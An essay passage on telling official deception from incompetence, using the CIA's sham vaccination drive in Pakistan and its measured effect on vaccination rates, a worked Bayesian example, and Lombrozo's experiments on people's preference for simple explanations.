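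If a run of failures helps nobody, incompetence becomes more likely. One of Davies's readers recalled a First World War speech in which the Russian liberal politician Pavel Miliukov went through the Tsarist government's failures and asked after each whether it was incompetence or treason. Miliukov plainly expected his listeners to conclude that it was treason, but the reader wrote that it turned out to be "just monstrous incompetence".

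### A vaccination drive run for spies

A proven deception should raise one's estimate of how common deception is, but it is hard to judge by how much. In 2011 the CIA was trying to find out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, in northern Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town, hoping his nurses would get into the compound and obtain DNA from the children to compare with samples from bin Laden's family. The vaccine was real, but the drive was a cover, and the plan to collect DNA apparently failed. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the press revealed the ruse in July.

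The Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccination since the early 2000s, and now had proof that at least one drive had been a front for spies. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how much this disclosure changed parents' behavior. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, they used a large household survey to compare children born before and after the disclosure. They also compared districts with strong and weak support for Islamist groups, on the assumption that parents would be more likely to believe the Taliban where that support was strong.

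Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose, using invented figures, that vaccination fell from 70 to 68 percent in districts with little Islamist support and from 65 to 48 percent in districts with a lot. The 2-point fall represents the change that was happening everywhere. Subtracting it from the 17-point fall leaves 15 points, or 23 percent of the original 65, as the estimated effect of the disclosure and the propaganda that followed.

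Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated that vaccination rates fell 23 to 39 percent in districts with strong Islamist support relative to those with weak support. In an earlier version, they estimated a decline of 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. Girls' rates fell more than boys', Medical Xpress (2021) reported. Their method can't detect an effect that was the same in every district, so the total damage may have been greater. It also can't fully separate parents' distrust from other changes in the strongly Islamist districts, such as attacks on vaccinators.

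Parents were right to become more suspicious, but an invented example shows how suspicious the evidence should have made them. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 1 percent chance that spy agencies make a practice of using vaccination drives as cover, in which case one drive in 1,000 is a cover. If they don't, she thinks the figure is one in a million. She should then put the chance that any particular drive is a cover at about one in 91,000.

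She now learns of one false drive among the last 1,000. The chance of at least one is 63 percent if spies make a practice of staging such drives and 0.1 percent if they don't. The likelihood ratio is about 630, so her probability that they make a practice of it rises from 1 percent to 86 percent. Her probability that the next drive is a cover rises to about one in 1,160. That is 79 times as high as before, but the people at her door are still more than 99.9 percent likely to be ordinary vaccinators. Unless she thinks a visit from a spy would be hundreds of times worse than measles or polio, she should have her child vaccinated.

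The result depends on her belief that the false drive was one among 1,000. If she knew of only three drives in her district and one had been a cover, a much higher estimate for the district would be reasonable. The case is evidence that the CIA would use vaccinators to hunt for a wanted man. It is weak evidence for the Taliban's claims that vaccines were meant to sterilise Muslims, and almost no evidence that health agencies in other countries hide a link between vaccines and autism. In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. That promise is weak evidence because it came from the government that ran the ruse, though being caught a second time would now do that government more harm.

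### What people do without base rates

Most people who argue about an official account don't have such rates, and experiments suggest that they use simplicity instead. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an imaginary alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, while two others would cause one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease.

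In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many aliens in a population of 750 had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, 67 percent of aliens have both of the common ones and under 7 percent have the single one, so the pair is ten times as probable. Yet 39 percent of the students chose the single disease. Across the eight versions, the students responded to the numbers, but as if they had started out thinking the single disease was about four times as probable as the pair. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since 69 percent of them could work out a joint probability when asked.

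Lombrozo then showed 108 students the aliens in groups on a screen, without stating any totals. When the pair of diseases was ten times as probable as the single disease, 41 percent still chose the single disease. Choosing it also seems to have distorted their memories of how common it was. In the version where the pair was twice as probable, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19 percent of aliens had it, and those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent. The true figure was under 7 percent.

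When Lombrozo explicitly told participants how many aliens had both diseases, 17 percent chose the single disease as the explanation, compared with 61 percent of those given the same figures without that statement. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made much less difference.

Later experiments have repeated the main result and refined it. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people judge how simple an explanation is by counting only the causes it leaves unexplained. Explaining insomnia and a poor appetite by depression seems simpler than treating them as separate conditions, although the first explanation mentions three conditions and the second two. This may be why an elaborate plot can seem simple if every step goes back to one decision.

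Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, traced part of the preference for simpler explanations to a confusion like the one between Sober's two razors. In three studies with 982 participants, they asked people to compare explanations that expressly ruled out other causes. In one example, an old clock had two problems, which either one fault or a pair of other faults could explain. When each fault occurred in 80 percent of clocks, clocks with only the pair were four times as common as clocks with only the single fault. Participants in the first study still judged the single fault more probable on average. They seem to have ignored the words that ruled out the other faults, as if the explanation had simply not mentioned them.

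People don't always prefer simple explanations. Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman ran seven experiments with 2,820 people, who preferred simple explanations when they had no statistics. This preference often shrank or reversed when they did, according to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults preferred simple explanations most strongly when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects.

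Disputes about officials often have that structure. If an agency has made a false statement and the file behind it is missing, a lie would explain both facts, while the innocent explanation needs an honest mistake and an unrelated clear-out of files. Someone who favours single causes by four to one will lean towards the lie, even if mistakes and clear-outs coincide more often than agencies lie. Students in Lombrozo's last experiment mostly overcame this preference because she told them how often the two causes occurred together. People judging an agency seldom have that number, and have to estimate it from how often the agency makes mistakes and how often it clears out its files.
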